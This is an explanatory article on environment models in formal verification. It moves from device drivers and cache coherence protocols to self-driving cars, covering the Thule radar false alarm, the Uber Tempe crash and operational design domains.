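# Environment models for verifying autonomous systems in an open world

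## What a verifier needs to know about the environment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a hardware or software system does what its designers require. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find faults in operating systems, embedded controllers and security-critical code. Whether a braking controller is safe depends on the road and the other vehicles on it, and whether an operating system component is correct depends on the programs and devices around it. A proof therefore requires an environment model, a formal description of everything outside the system that the proof takes into account. How to build one for a self-driving car, a robot or a software agent is an open research problem. For device drivers and memory protocols, engineers have built environment models good enough to find serious faults in real products, and those older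 cases show what an environment model has to supply.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure as one with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ, which is a precise statement of the property that the system must satisfy. The verifier, normally a program, answers yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of system and environment together that violates Φ. Some tools also attach a checkable proof to a "yes". In symbols the question is whether

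S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

which means that every run that S and E can produce together satisfies Φ. Testing tries some of the runs. The verifier has to account for all of them, including those that nobody thought of trying.

The system S and its environment E affect each other through a set of variables called the interface. For a braking controller, these might be the sensor readings it receives and the brake commands it sends. What happens in E matters to the proof only through its effect on the values of these variables.

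### A formula for "always"

Specifications of this kind usually come in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things develop over time. One version, linear temporal logic, recurs throughout the studies that Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list in their survey. Its formulas speak about a run, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The operator G, for "globally", means "at every state of the run from here on". A collision-avoidance requirement for a vehicle could read

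G (v > 0 → d ≥ d_min),

where v is the vehicle's speed, d its distance to the nearest other object and d_min a fixed safety margin. The arrow means "if … then". So the formula is true of a run exactly when, in each state of that run, the vehicle is either standing still or keeping its margin. It demands nothing of a stationary vehicle, and a parked car that somebody else drives into does not violate it.

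One bad state is enough to refute a formula of this shape, so a counterexample can be short and a person can read it. Proving the formula is harder, because runs may go on for ever. The usual method is to list states instead of runs. If the list contains every state that S and E can reach, and the condition inside the brackets holds in each, then G holds on every run of any length. E is indispensable because the value of d in the formula depends on where the other objects go, and only E can supply that information.

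### An operating system made of arbitrary answers

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware. It runs inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. According to a figure cited by Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, driver bugs caused 85% of Windows XP crashes. Their employer, Microsoft, had built the SLAM analysis engine and packaged it as the Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which checks a driver's source code against rules for using the kernel's functions.

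The driver is S, and its real environment is Windows. SDV can't use Windows itself as E because a tool for outside developers has to work without the Windows source code, and a model of millions of lines would be useless to a verifier anyway. Instead, SDV uses a modest C program with two parts. A harness calls the driver's routines, as the operating system would, and stubs replace the kernel functions that the driver calls.

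The stubs are crude. The real kernel function IoAllocateAdapterChannel, for example, takes five arguments and grants or refuses the driver a hardware resource depending on the state of the machine. SDV's stub ignores the arguments, picks an arbitrary number, and returns "success" if the number is zero and "insufficient resources" otherwise. The analysis assigns no probability to either result and follows both at every call, which is what verification researchers mean by a non-deterministic model. The harness is also non-deterministic. For many rules, it may call any of the driver's main routines, on any request, starting from an arbitrary state. Ball and colleagues call the whole model "hostile" to the driver. As a result, a driver that passes under this harness obeys the rule whatever the machine was doing beforehand.

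An interface like this can represent a good deal of the outside world. SDV found a fault in the Windows XP driver for the parallel port, 24,536 lines of code that had been through reviews and extensive testing. If the operating system asked the driver to close the port while a user was pulling the laptop out of its docking station, the driver reported the same request as complete twice. By the second report, the kernel might already have given the request's memory to another task. A tester would need very good timing to trigger this fault, but the driver's code represents the laptop's removal as a single flag, and the analysis tries both values.

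### One lock and three calls

SLAM's developers give the example of a rule about a spin lock, a variable that stops two tasks from using the same data at once. A driver must strictly alternate between acquiring the lock and releasing it. To check this, SLAM adds an error state, which the program enters if it acquires a lock it already holds or releases one it does not hold. Φ is then G ¬error, which means that no run ever enters the error state.

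A hypothetical driver has one lock, initially unlocked, and one routine, which acquires the lock, requests a resource from the kernel, and releases the lock. If the request fails, the routine returns immediately. The environment can do two things: call the routine any number of times, whenever the driver is idle, and answer the request with success or failure.

A state consists of the driver's position in the routine and the condition of the lock. Starting from an idle driver with an unlocked lock and following every possible choice gives this list:

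| State | Position | Lock | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | unlocked | environment calls the routine | 2 |
| 2 | before acquire | unlocked | driver acquires the lock | 3 |
| 3 | before request | locked | environment answers "success" | 4 |
| | | | environment answers "failure" | 5 |
| 4 | before release | locked | driver releases the lock | 1 |
| 5 | idle | locked | environment calls the routine | 6 |
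| 6 | before acquire | locked | driver acquires the lock again | error |

The error state is reachable by the path 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, error, which is a counterexample. The kernel denies the resource once, the routine returns with the lock still held, and the next call tries to acquire the lock again. On a real machine, the driver would then wait forever for a lock that only it can release. A developer would never see this on a test machine where the resource is always available.

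Suppose the programmer fixes the shortcut so that the routine also releases the lock after a refusal. Both answers in state 3 now lead to state 4. The reachable states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, every step from one of them leads to another of them, and none is the error state. This proves G ¬error however long the driver runs, without any information about how often the kernel refuses.

SDV does the same on a larger scale. It reduces the driver to a skeleton that keeps only the order of the calls and the facts about the data that are relevant to the rule. Ball and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-line driver with one lock reduces to about 200,000 states, two for each line, which a model checker (a program that explores state spaces exhaustively) can easily handle.

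### Why extra behaviour does no harm

The model lets the kernel refuse resources arbitrarily, which no real kernel does. For example, it permits a thousand refusals in a row on an idle machine, though Windows would presumably never produce them. The model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real environment and some others.

The proof still carries over. Let R be the set of runs that the driver can have with the real operating system, and M the set of runs that it can have with the model. If the model is an over-approximation, R is a subset of M, so if every run in M satisfies Φ, every run in R does too. This argument works for any property that one can judge run by run, as one can with G. However, a violation in M does not imply a violation in R. A run in M that violates Φ may lie outside R, and then the counterexample is spurious because that run cannot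 happen with the real operating system.

Some false alarms come from simplifying S, and the tool can remove many of these by itself. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) works through a driver that acquires its lock only if a variable x is positive and later releases it only if x is positive. The first skeleton leaves x out, so it contains a run that releases the lock without acquiring it. SLAM replays this run against the original code, finds that x would have to be both positive and not positive, adds the fact "x > 0" to the skeleton and starts again. With that one addition, the proof succeeds.

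No such replay is possible for E, because the tool has no operating system code to replay the run against. People have to notice that an alarm is absurd and correct the model by hand. In the 2006 study, Ball and colleagues traced every false alarm they found to an inaccuracy in a rule or in the environment model.

The verifier also does not check that R is a subset of M. Ball, Levin and Rajamani write only that a stub should "ideally" over-approximate the function it replaces, and some of SDV's stubs take shortcuts. For example, where a kernel function returns newly allocated memory, the stub picks from a small set of objects prepared in advance. A stub that allows too much causes a false alarm, which someone then fixes, but one that allows too little can lead to a wrong proof with nothing to reveal the error.

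### How often the alarms were false

The published rates are good, though less clear-cut than the headline figures suggest. In 2006 SDV reported 206 defects in 126 drivers that had been in use for years. Its developers investigated 65 of these defect reports with the drivers' owners and judged 53 to be real defects and 12 to be false alarms.

*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports that false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4% for drivers written to the older Windows interface, and to under 0.05% for those written to a newer, simpler one. These figures also count checks that timed out or otherwise gave no useful answer as false alarms. The 25.7% appears to add two percentages with different denominators, the 19.7% of reported defects that were false and the 6% of checks that gave no result. On the older interface, false defects alone fell from 31 of 157 reported defects to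 2 of 512.

Much of the improvement came from better environment models and rules. On the newer interface, the old engine reported 300 defects with the old models and rules, and 75 of them were false. With the revised models and rules, it reported 271 defects, none of them false. Ball and colleagues attribute this difference to the revised models and rules.

A year later Ball, Levin and Rajamani gave somewhat lower figures for the same release, with 90% of reported defects real on the older interface and 98% on the newer. The 2010 test suites included drivers with deliberately planted faults, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. By either set, false alarms were few enough for developers to accept the tool. Microsoft ran it on its own Windows 7 drivers after all its other checks, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft has since retired SDV. Its *SDV Deprecation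 Announcement* names CodeQL as the successor. CodeQL is a query tool built on entirely different technology, and it covers a broader range of driver projects.

### A memory protocol with no software in it

In a multicore chip, each processor keeps copies of recently used memory in its own small cache. When one processor writes to an address, the copies in other caches go stale. A cache coherence protocol is the exchange of messages that updates or discards those copies. *Modeling a Cache Coherence Protocol with the Guarded Action Language* (Meunier, Thierry-Mieg and Encrenaz, 2018) models the protocol of TSAR, a chip architecture intended for up to 1,024 cores. In TSAR, a shared second-level cache notifies the caches that hold a copy, counts their replies, and confirms the write only when all have replied. If the count is wrong, the second-level cache waits for ever, and messages queued behind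 the write can get stuck too.

Here S is the caches and the channels between them, and E is mainly the processors and whatever software they will run. That software could be anything, but modelling it took almost no effort because each processor could be represented as a small automaton that issues arbitrary reads and writes to arbitrary addresses. The model covers any program that uses only ordinary reads and writes, since such a program reaches the caches as a sequence of these requests. The message types and the five separate channels between the two levels of cache come directly from the protocol's definition.

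With two processors and two addresses, the model reproduced a real deadlock from an earlier version of the protocol. The chip's designers had needed a year of testing and simulation to detect and diagnose the deadlock, and another six months to correct it. Meunier and colleagues report that once the model existed, a master's student with little verification experience found the deadlock easily.

The simplifications of the system are less safe than those of the environment because they leave out behaviours. The model has only a handful of processors and caches with a single line each, so a proof about it does not automatically cover the full chip. Proofs for any number of identical processes require separate techniques. The team argued from the protocol's symmetry that three processors and two addresses would be enough to produce every kind of message exchange. Even that configuration had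 around a billion states in the first modelling language they tried, too many to search completely.

### Two conditions

Seshia and colleagues name cache coherence and device drivers as the traditional success stories of formal verification. In both, the verifier knew the interface between the system and its environment. The kernel's functions have published names, arguments and return values, and the coherence protocol has a finite set of messages, so engineers could list every way the environment might act on the system before they knew anything about the environment itself.

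Both also had an over-approximation under which the property could still hold, and constructing one takes more care than it may seem. A model in which anything may happen at any moment over-approximates every environment, but it is useless for nearly every proof. If the environment in the lock example could also change the lock variable directly, the repaired driver would fail along with the faulty one. The rules limiting the environment's arbitrary choices have to allow everything that can really happen while excluding enough for a correct system to pass.

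How tight the environment model must be depends on Φ. Many of SDV's stubs could return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, even if the real function never would. This caused no problems for years because the existing rules did not depend on this behaviour. When Microsoft began to check that drivers never use a null pointer, the same stubs produced numerous false alarms. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, and estimate that modelling the environment for a new class of drivers takes several weeks to several months, working closely with people who know that class well.

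## Why an open environment cannot be listed in advance

Engineers verifying device drivers and memory protocols could list every influence on the system in advance because the interface was known. No such list exists for a public road, where a self-driving car meets other vehicles, cyclists, dogs and fallen branches, so whoever writes its environment model has to decide what to include.

The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes three things that the modeller may not know. He writes x_E for the variables that describe the state of the environment, such as the position and speed of each nearby car. In the simplest case, a rule f gives their values at the next moment:

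x_E(t + 1) = f(x_E(t), z(t), θ).

Here z(t) is what the system does at time t, such as how hard it brakes, and θ is the set of fixed numbers, or parameters, in the rule.

Under parameter uncertainty, the modeller knows everything about the model except the values of its parameters, θ. Suppose the model assumes that the car in front slows down at a constant rate a whenever its driver brakes. From 20 metres per second (45 mph), it then stops within v²/2a, which is 40 metres if a is 5 m/s² and 25 metres if a is 8 m/s². The modeller does not know a for this car, but can measure it in a sample of cars or carry out the proof for every value between 5 and 8 m/s².

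When the dynamics are uncertain, f itself is unknown. Seshia's example is an autonomous car overtaking a line of five slow cars in the next lane. Its lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, supplies the position and speed of all five. Any of their drivers might suddenly pull out, and nobody has a rule that predicts when.

Uncertainty about variables means that x_E is itself incomplete. If a mattress slides off a roof rack and the model has no variable for it, none of the model's runs has a mattress on the road. Arbitrary choices do not fill this gap, although they worked well for device drivers, where the harness in Microsoft's tool chose arbitrary values for variables that somebody had already written down. A model that lets five cars be anywhere, at any speed, still cannot represent the mattress.

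Seshia considers the dynamics and the variables much harder to deal with than the parameters. In a later talk, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2021), Seshia ranked unknown agents and objects as the hardest of all. He proposed using probabilistic programs for parameters, learning from data for behaviour, and analysing the system's assumptions for unknown objects.

### A formula over a set that nobody has

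The safety requirement for the overtaking car is that its distance from every object stays above zero. Seshia writes it as

G [ ⋀_{o ∈ Obj} dist(x_AV, x_o) > 0 ],

where x_AV is the position of the autonomous vehicle, x_o the position of object o, and Obj the set of objects in the environment. The large ⋀ means "and", so the formula is shorthand for one condition per member of Obj. With five cars, A to E, the verifier has five distances to check in every state.

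In the formula, "every object" includes only the members of Obj, which someone has to supply. Unlike the English phrase, it leaves out things that nobody has thought of. If the designer's set is {A, B, C, D, E} and a cyclist is riding between C and D, a successful proof covers the distances to those five objects but not the distance to the cyclist.

Leaving an object out of the environment model also makes the proof easier, because it removes a condition that might have failed. If the designer forgets cyclists, the verifier is more likely to return "yes", and it gives no warning that they are missing, just as it gives none when a kernel stub allows too little.

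The spin-lock rule did not have this problem because whether a device driver holds a lock is part of the state of S, and the environment matters only through its effect on what S does. A collision is a relation between S and something in E, so the specification has to refer to environment variables. Seshia gets around this by restating the requirement for the objects that the sensors detect, which works only under a further assumption about the sensors.

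### If anything may happen, every design fails

On a road, the proof is impossible if a cautious modeller follows the example of the device drivers and allows the listed objects any behaviour at all.

If a car in the next lane is one metre from the autonomous vehicle and travelling at the same speed, it can close the gap in half a second by moving sideways at 2 metres per second. In that time, braking at 8 m/s² makes the autonomous vehicle fall back by one metre (½ · 8 · 0.5²), a fraction of its own length. Swerving away may be impossible, since the model also allows a car on the other side to move in at the same time. The verifier will therefore find a counterexample for every controller, except that under the earlier formula with v > 0, a car that never leaves its parking space would pass.

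These counterexamples can really happen, because drivers do sometimes swerve into the car beside them, whereas the Windows tool's counterexamples were spurious and an engineer could remove them by correcting a stub. If the modeller rules out such swerves, the model no longer over-approximates the road, and the proof depends on an assumption that a real driver can break. But the verifier rejects good and bad controllers alike if the modeller allows them. Usable models therefore limit what other drivers do or assign probabilities to how often they do it, and somebody has to justify those limits and probabilities with evidence about actual traffic.

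### Four claims under one name

Researchers tend to describe the incompleteness of environment models in sweeping terms. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), a working group of the engineering association IEEE, write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* of many "unknown unknowns" that designers neither anticipate nor understand when they build and validate a system. They argue that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is "inherently impossible", so the designer has to rely on expectations about what could happen. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), engineers at Bosch, make a similar argument about what they call an open context in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. They hold that public roads have infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects, and that no formal description can be complete.

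Both are positions that experienced practitioners state without proof. They also treat at least four claims as one, and these are worth separating because extra work helps with some far more than with others.

The mildest claim is that nobody knows how many agents there will be. If all cars fit the same description, the modeller can write it once and let the number of copies vary. For some classes of system, there are techniques that prove a property for every number of copies at once. Only a limited number of cars can fit within braking distance anyway. More work, mostly mathematical, can solve this problem in favourable cases.

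If some kinds of object are unknown, more effort makes the list longer but never shows that it is complete. If a fleet drives for a year without meeting a new kind of object, that is good evidence that new kinds are rare on the roads it used. Keeping the vehicle to places where few kinds turn up narrows the gap in the list but doesn't close it.

A modeller may also leave out something familiar without knowing that it matters. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives the example of traffic lights that change when a metal detector under the road registers a waiting vehicle. Bicycles often contain too little iron to set it off. The engineers had certainly heard of bicycles, but they modelled vehicles by their metal, and bicycles did not fit that model.

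John McCarthy called this difficulty the "qualification problem". Nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for an action to have its usual result. Smith uses a purchase contract for a refrigerator to show how quickly such a list becomes unmanageable. The contract requires an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer puts a running toaster inside, turns the refrigerator upside down, spins it at 10,000 revolutions per minute, or unplugs it, and complains that it is too warm. Anyone would blame the use and not the refrigerator, but a contract that ruled out such use would have to describe proper use, and every description relies on further conditions that nobody has written down.

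Which parts of the environment matter also depends on the system. Poddey and colleagues point out that metal structures along a road can be important to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. An engineer therefore can't finish the environment model before choosing the sensors. A team can consider how each sensor would respond to each thing it knows of, but it can't go through every combination of circumstances, and a model that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world itself.

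The last claim is that the environment changes. A model of city traffic from 2016 would probably not have included rental electric scooters. Poddey and colleagues expect new characteristics and interactions to appear suddenly after a product's release, and Leahy and colleagues add that the autonomous system can itself cause the change. For example, if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, more pedestrians may step into the road, and data on crossing behavior from before the cars arrived will be out of date. Because these facts do not exist before release, the problem can be solved only afterwards, and only if someone keeps checking the old assumptions.

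### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, part of the American early-warning system for ballistic missiles, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected off it. Smith credits the people at a hastily convened conference with doubting the warning, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command needed about 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Smith took his account from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports published two months after the event, so the details of who decided what may be unreliable.

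The moon's existence, parameters and dynamics were all known, and astronomers could have told the designers to the minute when it would rise over Thule. By Smith's account, the designers had just not predicted the reflection, which makes this a pure case of the qualification problem.

Smith uses the alarm to ask whether a proof of correctness would have prevented it, and answers no. A designer forms a model of the part of the world the program will deal with, then writes the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the two agree. Suppose the model contains missiles, aircraft and random noise, and the specification is "raise the alarm if and only if missiles are approaching". A program that raises the alarm for any strong, persistent echo from above the horizon that is not an aircraft may satisfy this specification, since in the model only missiles produce such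 echoes. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He argues that logic has a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but none of how the model relates to the world.

Simulation would not have helped either if the engineers had built it from the same model. They would have simulated missile attacks and quiet nights, and the program would have handled both. Poddey and colleagues explain that when engineers derive tests from the assumptions behind a design, the results appear to confirm those assumptions, even false ones. They call this a "misleading argument" and consider it more harmful than a lack of evidence, because a team without evidence at least knows it has none.

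Smith's conclusion is stronger than his example supports. A team preparing a proof has to write down its assumptions, which gives people a chance to ask what else in the sky reflects radar, and someone who asked might well have thought of the moon. Smith himself says that attempts at proof often reveal errors in this way. But he is right that no step in the proof itself would have prompted the question.

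### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents in the United States, obtained the recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

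| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
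| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would walk into the SUV's path until it was too late to stop.

Two design decisions explain most of the table. First, the software predicted where an object would go partly from a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. The class "other" had no goal, so the software treated such objects as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk, although the software could extrapolate a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Second,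 the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes. The woman's class kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax oversight.

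Uber knew before the Tempe crash that pedestrians sometimes crossed between intersections, and it knew that they mattered. The investigators' findings therefore do not support citing the crash as proof that the road is full of things nobody can foresee. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered jaywalkers. The software still had no functionality to anticipate them, but more effort would have closed this particular gap.

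The faulty model in this case was also part of the car. An autonomous vehicle needs a simplified description of its surroundings to plan, and Leahy and colleagues note that nobody has a clear method for verifying that such a description matches the environment. A verifier treats this description as part of S and could in principle find the fault, if the verifier's own environment model included people pushing bicycles across the road between intersections. But if the people who write that environment model share the software designers' assumptions about where pedestrians cross, the proof will succeed despite the fault.

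### Positions, sizes and speeds

An engineer might reply that a car does not need to identify objects to avoid hitting them, because collision is a matter of geometry. Seshia's formula uses distances and not object classes, so it should be enough to treat every object as a box with a position, a size and a speed, and to keep clear of all the boxes.

This largely removes the problem of unknown kinds of object from the specification, since a mattress, a runaway wheel and an object with no name all become boxes. The Tempe crash supports this approach. The SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits on automatic braking (at most 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² per second), stopping from its speed at that point takes about 42 metres. A program that had kept the pedestrian's successive positions and extended the line through them would probably have predicted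 her crossing in time for the SUV to stop, however it classified her. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

Predicting how far a stationary object could move requires knowing what kind of object it is. In two seconds, a person who steps off the kerb can get perhaps 3 metres, a parked car that pulls away at 4 m/s² gets 8 metres (½ · 4 · 2²), and a lamp-post stays where it is. All three start as stationary boxes with no history of movement from which to extrapolate, so a model without kinds has to give them the same limit on how far they can move. If the limit is 8 metres, the autonomous car has to treat every lamp-post as if it could block two or three lanes, and it cannot drive down the street. If the limit is zero, the model rules out people stepping off kerbs. Uber's software came close to using a limit of zero for objects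 it classed as "other", which it ignored unless they were directly in the vehicle's path.

Boxes also leave out how objects are connected. Two cars joined by a tow rope appear as two boxes several metres apart, and an autonomous car might try to merge into the gap even though every position, size and speed in its model is right. Someone carrying a ladder on one shoulder, with 2 metres sticking out behind, can turn a quarter circle in a second, which swings the far end at about 3 metres per second while the carrier stays in place. Classifying the object in Tempe as a bicycle did harm, because the software predicted that it would travel along the lane, as it would with a rider, when it was moving across the lane at walking pace.

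Finally, a car must not try to avoid every object. It should drive through steam and spray, and over a plastic bag if the alternative is to brake hard in front of a lorry. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would lead to unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car's wheels are always at distance zero from the road, so Obj never meant every physical thing, and whoever fills the set has already sorted things into kinds.

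A good engineering compromise is to represent objects by kind where that narrows the prediction, and to represent anything the software can't identify as a box, with cautious limits on how far the box may move. This makes the list of kinds less critical, but it doesn't account for influences that never come near the vehicle. Low sun can blind a camera without being an obstacle, and the moon was some 380,000 kilometres away when it caused a false alarm at the Thule radar.

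## Setting the boundary of the model

An environment model for a public road has to leave out most of the world, and a proof that uses the model assumes that the omitted part makes no difference. For automated vehicles, engineers record much of the decision about what to leave out in the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) quotes the usual definition, which comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Under that definition, an ODD can restrict the place, the weather and the time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

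An ODD is only part of an environment model. It may say that there are cyclists on the route, but it leaves open what they do. In the notation of the verification question, let odd be true in every state in which all the stated conditions hold. A proof that relies on the ODD then establishes

S ∥ E ⊨ (G odd) → Φ,

which means that every run that stays inside the ODD throughout satisfies Φ. This promises less than a passenger might expect. If fog closes in after ten minutes, the run has left the ODD, and the formula is true of it even if the vehicle hit something in the third minute. Engineers therefore need a stronger statement, under which Φ holds up to the moment of exit and for as long as the vehicle needs to reach a safe stop. A shuttle that brakes gently from 20 km/h, at 2.5 m/s², needs 2.2 seconds and about 6 metres.

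### How a standard divides up the road

The international standard for writing an ODD is ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as part of the series *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. It sorts operating conditions into layers under three main headings. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as lanes, road edges, junctions and roadworks, and they include traffic lights and movable bridges even though these change. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each heading divides further. Weather, for example, splits into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Whoever writes an ODD chooses how many levels of detail to include.

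The standard also distinguishes three domains that people tend to call by one name. The ODD describes the conditions the designers built the system for. The target operational domain (TOD) is the real place where someone wants to use it, and the current operational domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle right now. The danger lies in TOD \ ODD, the conditions that occur in the real place but that the design does not cover. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in a TOD, so it asks for objective boundaries and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses one. An objective boundary would presumably be "up to 5 mm of rain per hour" rather than "light rain".

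Marko and colleagues argue that anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong, yet nobody can write a finite operational design domain (ODD) without making one. They think the division is fairly safe on motorways, where the usual objects and their behaviour are well known. Even there, a designer may forget that a pedestrian or cyclist could be on the motorway illegally.

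### A small ODD, and who can check it

Here is an invented ODD for a low-speed shuttle, with a column for whether the shuttle can check each condition by itself.

| Subject | Condition | Can the shuttle check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Route | a mapped 2 km loop between a station and a hospital | yes, from satellite positioning and its map |
| Road surface | paved and not slippery | partly: wheel slip reveals ice once the shuttle is on it |
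| Roadworks | none on the loop | partly: it can detect cones ahead, but not around the corner |
| Air temperature | above 3 °C | yes |
| Rain | up to 5 mm per hour | roughly, with a windscreen sensor |
| Visibility | at least 50 m | partly: fog weakens lidar echoes, but an empty square also returns few |
| Light | daylight | yes |
| Data connection | control room reachable within half a second | yes, by sending test messages |
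| Own speed | up to 20 km/h | yes |
| Other vehicles | no faster than 30 km/h | only for vehicles that its sensors detect |
| People | nobody enters the lane faster than 3 m/s | only once the person is in view |

One thermometer reading is enough to check the temperature, but "no roadworks on the loop" is harder to check because it is a claim about every metre of the route, including those out of sight. The collision formula had the same problem, since it was a claim about every object in a set that nobody had. The shuttle's sensors cannot confirm that there are no roadworks in places they do not cover. Someone else may be able to check, since the city knows where it has issued permits and an employee can drive the loop each morning. However, the standard does not require monitoring of ODD conditions, so an ODD can conform to it and still contain entries that nobody checks during operation.

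### Classes, leftovers and extra variables

Within the ODD, the modeller still has to choose the variables. A fixed list of classes, such as car, bus, cyclist and pedestrian, has advantages. Each class can have its own limits on movement, estimated from data about that class. An engineer can also immediately understand a counterexample in which a cyclist turns left in front of the shuttle, and judge whether it could happen. On a fenced industrial site, where the operator decides who comes in, such a list may be enough.

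The weakness of an environment model for public roads is that it may leave out a relevant phenomenon. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that recorded driving data helps only if the recording format can represent the phenomenon or somebody notices it while reviewing the drives. For example, a format that assigns every object to one of four classes will not show that a fifth class exists.

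Adding a class called "unknown object" makes the list complete by definition, at least for things the sensors detect. The modeller still has to limit how far an unknown object can move, which raises the same difficulties as it did for lamp-posts and parked cars. A complete list also doesn't reduce the work of testing by itself. As Neurohr and colleagues point out, testing takes less work only when engineers can argue that some class of scenario may be left out, and that argument is hardest to make for a class defined as everything else.

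A catch-all class works well when one response suits everything in it. If the shuttle should stop for a mattress, a fallen branch and a lost suitcase, they can share a class. A plastic bag and a concrete block of the same size call for different responses, so they need separate classes.

The modeller can also add variables, which is the only way to represent influences that are not objects. One variable for "camera blinded" covers low sun, oncoming headlights and mud on the lens because it records the effect at the interface rather than its cause, like the flag for an undocked laptop in the Windows parallel-port driver. However, each additional yes/no variable can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. Each variable also needs a justified rule for how it changes.

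### When a larger model pays

Damm and Finkbeiner formalized the choice of variables in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (2011). They call the set of environment variables in a model its perimeter. A strategy is a rule that picks the system's next action from what it has observed so far. Adding a variable is worthwhile if some strategy that takes it into account can avoid violations that strategies without it cannot.

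Their example is a driver assistance system with two objectives in order of priority: never reach an unsafe state, and never brake. An obstacle ahead triggers a warning. If the car does not brake, it may reach the unsafe state, and tyre damage can cause this even if it brakes. The smaller of their two models has no lanes, so a warning may concern an obstacle in the car's own lane or in the next one. The larger model includes lanes, and the warning appears only for an obstacle in the car's own lane.

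The table scores the possible strategies for a car that stays in its lane. A score of 2 means the car meets both objectives, 1 means it stays safe but brakes, and 0 means it ends up in the unsafe state.

| What happens | Never brake | Brake at a warning, no lanes in the model | Brake at a warning, lanes in the model | Always brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no obstacle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| obstacle in the other lane | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
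| obstacle in own lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| obstacle in own lane, then tyre damage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without lanes, never braking is better in the second row and braking at a warning is better in the third, so neither strategy is at least as good as the other in every case. With lanes, braking at a warning is at least as good as both alternatives in every row. Damm and Finkbeiner call such a strategy "remorsefree" dominant. If p(t, d) is the score of strategy t when the environment produces the disturbances d, then t dominates s when

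p(t, d) ≥ p(s, d) for every d.

Someone who chose t never has reason to wish they had chosen s. Strategy t doesn't have to succeed every time. Braking at a warning is dominant even though every strategy fails in the last row.

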